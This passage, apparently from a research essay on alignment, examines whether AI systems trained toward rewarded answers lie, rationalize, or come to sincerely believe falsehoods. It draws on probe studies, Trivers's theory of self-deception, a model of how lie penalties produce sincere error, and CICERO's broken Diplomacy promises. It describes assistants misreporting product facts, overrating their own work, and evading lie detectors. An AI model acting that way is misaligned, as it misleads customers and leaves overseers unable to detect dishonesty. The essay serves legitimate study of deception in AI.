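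An AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 is too low to show that every answer was fixed in advance. The early probes may also have detected something simpler, such as the model's uncertainty about the question, since an unsure model is more likely to follow a hint. Recovering the hint at the start is unsurprising because it is in the prompt, and the later probes could recover it well even when the model didn't follow it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether these features cause the motivated reasoning. Their models had no special training to reach the hinted answers, so the results may not apply to conclusions that training has rewarded.

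Choosing an answer early doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it either. A model that reads an expert's opinion may accept it, then write reasons for what it now treats as true. In that case, the written reasoning didn't persuade the model, but the model could still hold a false belief.

Williams and colleagues' results more clearly support the view that the written reasoning justifies an existing habit. Their model learned the harmful replies without any written reasoning, so the behavior came first. When questioned, the model also sometimes seemed to give the right reasons for treating susceptible users differently. Yet the researchers speculate that it may have internalized the justifications it gives to users and carried them into the scratchpad. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect the real process, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

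An investigator could learn more by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose they replace the assistant's argument for 5G with an accurate summary of the specifications and ask the assistant to continue. If it still says "yes", the original argument probably wasn't what convinced it. If it now says "no", its answer depends on the reasoning, and a biased argument could change what it relies on in the rest of the conversation. The investigator could check this by restoring the original argument and asking which phones will work on a 5G-only network.

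The answer may differ between easy and hard questions. Howe and Carroll believe that their models didn't need written reasoning to answer correctly, which makes it easier for a model to choose an answer first and justify it later. When a model can solve a problem only by working through it in writing, it can't know the correct answer in advance, though it can still know which answer will be rewarded. An assistant that has learned to call its market analyses thorough can begin with that verdict and never look for gaps. It would then have no true judgment to hide or for a probe to find, so its praise would be closer to indifference to the truth than to a knowing misreport.

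A justification could also turn into a belief as training continues. Howe and Carroll's updates reinforced whole responses, so the models learned from the arguments as well as the answers. If the shopping assistant writes a new argument for 5G each time and training reinforces the successful ones, it is in effect learning from varied texts that support the false claim. Slocum and colleagues found that varied, consistent documents were good at implanting beliefs. Repeated reward might therefore make an assistant believe arguments it first produced only to justify its answer. Testing this would require measuring its belief after each round of training, on tasks where the false answer earns no reward.

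## Whether punishing lies favors sincere error

Developers may start to penalize lies if they find that an assistant tells customers a phone has 5G while knowing that it doesn't. The assistant can then avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by coming to believe that the phone has 5G, because a sincere error isn't a lie. Some evolutionary theorists think that a similar pressure led humans to deceive themselves.

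### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Self-deception is hard to explain by natural selection, because an animal that misperceives the world should cope with it less well. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), the biologist Robert Trivers sees little prospect of a solitary animal benefiting from it. His main explanation is that self-deception helps in deceiving others. Lying is stressful, and a listener who cares about the subject can look for signs of stress in the liar's eyes, voice or sweaty palms. A speaker who is unaware of the deception doesn't show this stress. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* lists three signs of lying that Trivers describes: nervousness, a rehearsed manner that comes from trying to hide it, and the mental effort of suppressing the truth while inventing something plausible.

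In this account, the mind keeps the truth but tends to store it unconsciously, and it stores the false information consciously, where other people will come across it first. As evidence, Trivers describes an experiment by Gur and Sackeim in which people tried to recognize their own voices. Some people denied hearing their own voice, but their skin showed the electrical response that normally accompanies recognizing it. Afterward, almost all of them were unaware of the mistake. The skin response is a rough human counterpart to a truth probe, since it can distinguish the voices even when the person answers incorrectly.

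The psychologist William von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that believing one's own falsehood removes the mental effort of lying and can reduce the punishment if others discover the deception. This saves effort during the conversation, but it saves no memory if the mind stores both the truth and the falsehood. In that case, it doesn't support the capacity argument's claim that the truth disappears. Commentators asked whether the theory needs the mind to store both. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that neither this question nor the nine others they addressed required major changes to the theory.

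### Paying people to persuade

The economists Schwardmann and van der Weele tested part of the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich ten minutes to solve 15 pattern puzzles from an intelligence test, and ranked each person within a group of four. Half the participants, called contestants, then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in brief face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The control group didn't yet know about the interviews.

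Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group. To encourage honesty, the researchers drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the participant's stated probability, the participant got a lottery with that chance of winning €3. Otherwise, the participant won €3 only if they were in the top two. Anyone who overstated their confidence risked betting on themselves when the lottery offered better odds.

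Since half of the participants were in the top two, accurate estimates would have averaged about 50%. The control group averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%. If the prospect of persuading someone had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 5% of the time. The difference also lost statistical significance when the researchers left out one control participant who had answered 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 54.4% against 60.8%, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

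The researchers varied contestants' confidence at random to test whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a colored ball picked by a computer from a set of 20. For contestants in the top two, 15 of the balls were black and 5 were red, while for the others the numbers were reversed. Some contestants therefore got misleading news about their performance by chance. Each contestant then met four employers and told them only the probability of having finished in the top two. The employers earned money for judging this probability accurately.

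Each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points after the researchers accounted for the probability the contestant stated, so employers seem to have responded to more than the stated number. But the benefit of self-deception would be small. At 0.32 points each, the extra 4 to 6 points of confidence among people who expected to persuade someone would raise an employer's estimate by 1 or 2 points.

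The experiments are also better evidence about persuasion than about detection. If people deceive themselves to avoid getting caught, self-deception should help most when listeners are good at spotting lies. In a third of the interview sessions, employers took a three-minute lesson on lie detection. But because of a fault in the random feedback, very few contestants in those sessions received misleading news, which made the results hard to interpret. The contestants also didn't know about the lesson, so these sessions couldn't have shown whether a greater risk of detection leads to more self-deception.

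Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. The added confidence made them more persuasive. Their self-deception therefore depended partly on which evidence they looked for, as it would for an assistant that never looks up the phone's specifications.

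### Self-deception without an audience

Wentworth objects in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* that much motivated reasoning has no audience, as when he persuades himself to keep playing a computer game late at night. Even with an audience, self-deception can backfire. People instinctively explain why they did nothing wrong when an apology would obviously get them a better result. He accepts that the social theory fits some cases. Someone who arrives hours late to pick up a partner may defend himself better if he believes his own excuse. But he thinks the theory would not have predicted the other examples.

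He suggests that motivated reasoning harmed even our ancestors. He thinks human intelligence evolved too recently and quickly for selection to have removed all its faults, and that motivated reasoning is a side effect of the ability to plan far ahead. Byrnes, who regards motivated reasoning as a natural result of searching for pleasant thoughts, questions whether it is recent and asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse ever does it.

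In other replies, one reader notes that gamblers and competitors overestimate their chances even when doing so brings no obvious short-term reward, though Wentworth's explanation seems to require one. Another defends the habit behind motivated reasoning, which is to look for a good reason for what one is doing or for what other people say. This reader argues that the habit usually helps people cooperate, and that it is hard to know in advance when it will mislead them.

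In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) had already proposed a narrower version of the theory. He calls the original theory powerful but overapplied, and argues that self-deception is adaptive only when there is an audience that can detect deception. Trivers allows for other causes, including optimism that might help even a solitary animal. He also admits that his unconscious habit of stealing small objects often works against him, as when he pockets the chalk while lecturing and has nothing to write with.

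Wentworth's objection is strong against the claim that persuasion explains motivated reasoning in general. It is weaker against the idea that punishing lies could cause self-deception, because developers who check an assistant for lies are the audience that Pinker's version requires.

### A penalty on the gap between report and belief

The two-parameter model of fine-tuning can show what such a penalty would do. The assistant's belief is *b*, its report is *r*, and the override *v* is the difference between them. A value of 1 stands for the truth and −1 for the falsehood. Penalizing lies adds *M*(*r* − *b*)² to the training loss. This equals *Mv*², and the capacity cost is already *Lv*², so the penalty has the same effect as raising *L* to *L* + *M*. If *K* is the capability pressure, the belief settles at

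*b* = (*K* − *c*)/(*K* + *c*), where *c* = (*L* + *M*)/(1 + *L* + *M*)

As *M* grows, *c* approaches 1 and the override shrinks to zero. The belief and the report then meet at

(*K* − 1)/(*K* + 1)

This is a weighted average of the two answers. The raters' answer, −1, has a weight of 1, and the other tasks' answer, 1, has a weight of *K*. The table shows the results for *L* = 0.1.

| Penalty *M* | Belief, *K* = 5 | Report, *K* = 5 | Belief, *K* = 0.2 | Report, *K* = 0.2 |
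|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.82 | 0.38 | −0.88 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.54 | −0.64 | −0.67 |
| Very large | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Without a penalty, both assistants' beliefs lean toward the truth, but they state the falsehood. A large penalty stops both from lying. Under strong capability pressure, the assistant becomes mostly honest, although its belief becomes somewhat less accurate. Under weak capability pressure, the penalty replaces the lie with a sincere error. The customer then hears almost the same false answer as before, and an investigator can no longer expose it by finding out what the assistant believes.

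The change doesn't require a severe penalty. With *K* = 0.2, the belief moves to the false side once *M* exceeds 0.15. With *K* above 1, it stays on the true side no matter how large the penalty is.

The penalty also matters when developers train on the sales answer alone, so that *K* is zero. With *L* = 0.1, a penalty of *M* = 1 makes the belief's slow drift toward the falsehood about eight times faster. A short training run that would otherwise leave part of the true belief in place could then remove most of that belief.

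Rewarding true answers directly removes the conflict. If the raters know that the phone lacks 5G and reward the assistant for saying so, a true belief with no override satisfies every part of the loss at once. Partial checking helps too. Suppose that fact-checkers who want the truth rate a share *p* of the answers, and customers who want the falsehood rate the rest. With a very large penalty on lies, the belief and the report meet at

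(*K* + 2*p* − 1)/(*K* + 1)

With *K* = 0.2, this is on the true side as long as the fact-checkers rate more than 40% of the answers.

The two-parameter model assumes that developers can measure exactly the gap between what an AI believes and what it reports. In practice they would need a lie detector, and Cundy reports in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that training with one can lead either to honesty or to undetected dishonesty.

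### CICERO's changing plans

A speaker can mislead people even when it says what it believes. In 2022, Meta introduced CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. One part of the system planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages based on the current plan. CICERO could promise to support another player's attack when it planned to do so, then change its plan after sending the message and attack that player instead.

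Some people call it deception when an agent makes sincere promises and breaks them once a better move appears, because this can mislead its allies as effectively as lying. The agent only has to be wrong about its own future behavior. On this view, training could favor that error, because an agent that expects to stay loyal writes more convincing promises. Keeping the error may also be simpler than predicting the betrayal and hiding it. This is Trivers's argument about self-deception applied to a machine, and it implies that an investigator could search the system for a lie without finding one.

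Others reply that CICERO was reporting its current plan. A player who asks for help with an attack describes what he intends now, and hasn't necessarily promised to do it whatever happens. They also see no clear evidence that the planner considered how messages would affect other players, or that CICERO made any prediction about its own loyalty that could be wrong. The language model received only the current plan and nothing about the alternatives, much like a press secretary who is told only what to announce.

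It would help to know what the planner represented when the message was sent. If it already rated a betrayal as the likely next move, the system contained information that contradicted its promise, even though the part that wrote the message did not. That would resemble Trivers's picture of a sincere conscious mind with the truth stored elsewhere. If the planner found the betrayal only later, the message accurately described the plan at the time, and the plan then changed. Better tools for inspecting such systems could distinguish these cases, which is impossible from the messages alone.

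Penalizing CICERO for messages that differed from its current plan would not have made it a more reliable ally, because a message could match the plan when it was written and the plan could change later. A penalty on broken promises would have addressed the problem more directly. Training for capability should make an agent better at predicting its own betrayals, since foreseeing them lets it plan for the consequences. But better self-prediction might not help by itself, because in a game that rewards betrayal, the agent could make the same promises knowing that it would break them.

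### How training differs from evolution

A chatbot has no facial expressions or sweaty palms to reveal that it is lying, so customer ratings don't favor a chatbot that believes what it says unless lying makes its answers inconsistent. In the two-parameter model, *M* stays near zero until developers look for lies in some other way.

Lying also takes mental effort that can give a person away, but a standard language model performs about the same amount of computation for each token of a true answer as for a false one, so lying causes no similar hesitation. Models that reason in writing may be a partial exception, because the extra work of lying can appear in the text. Storing both the truth and a rule for misreporting it takes up very little of a large model's capacity.

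Evolution also acts on statements far less directly than training does. At most, natural selection can favor a general tendency toward self-deception, which then affects particular beliefs. Developers can score a single answer about 5G, and the resulting update can change the belief behind it.

This means that developers, unlike evolution, can look up the phone's specifications and reward the assistant for stating them correctly, without measuring what it believes. They can't look up whether a market analysis is thorough, so for judgments like that they may be more tempted to check only whether the assistant is sincere. Other training may not correct these judgments either, which makes a penalty on lies more likely to produce an assistant that sincerely overrates its own work.
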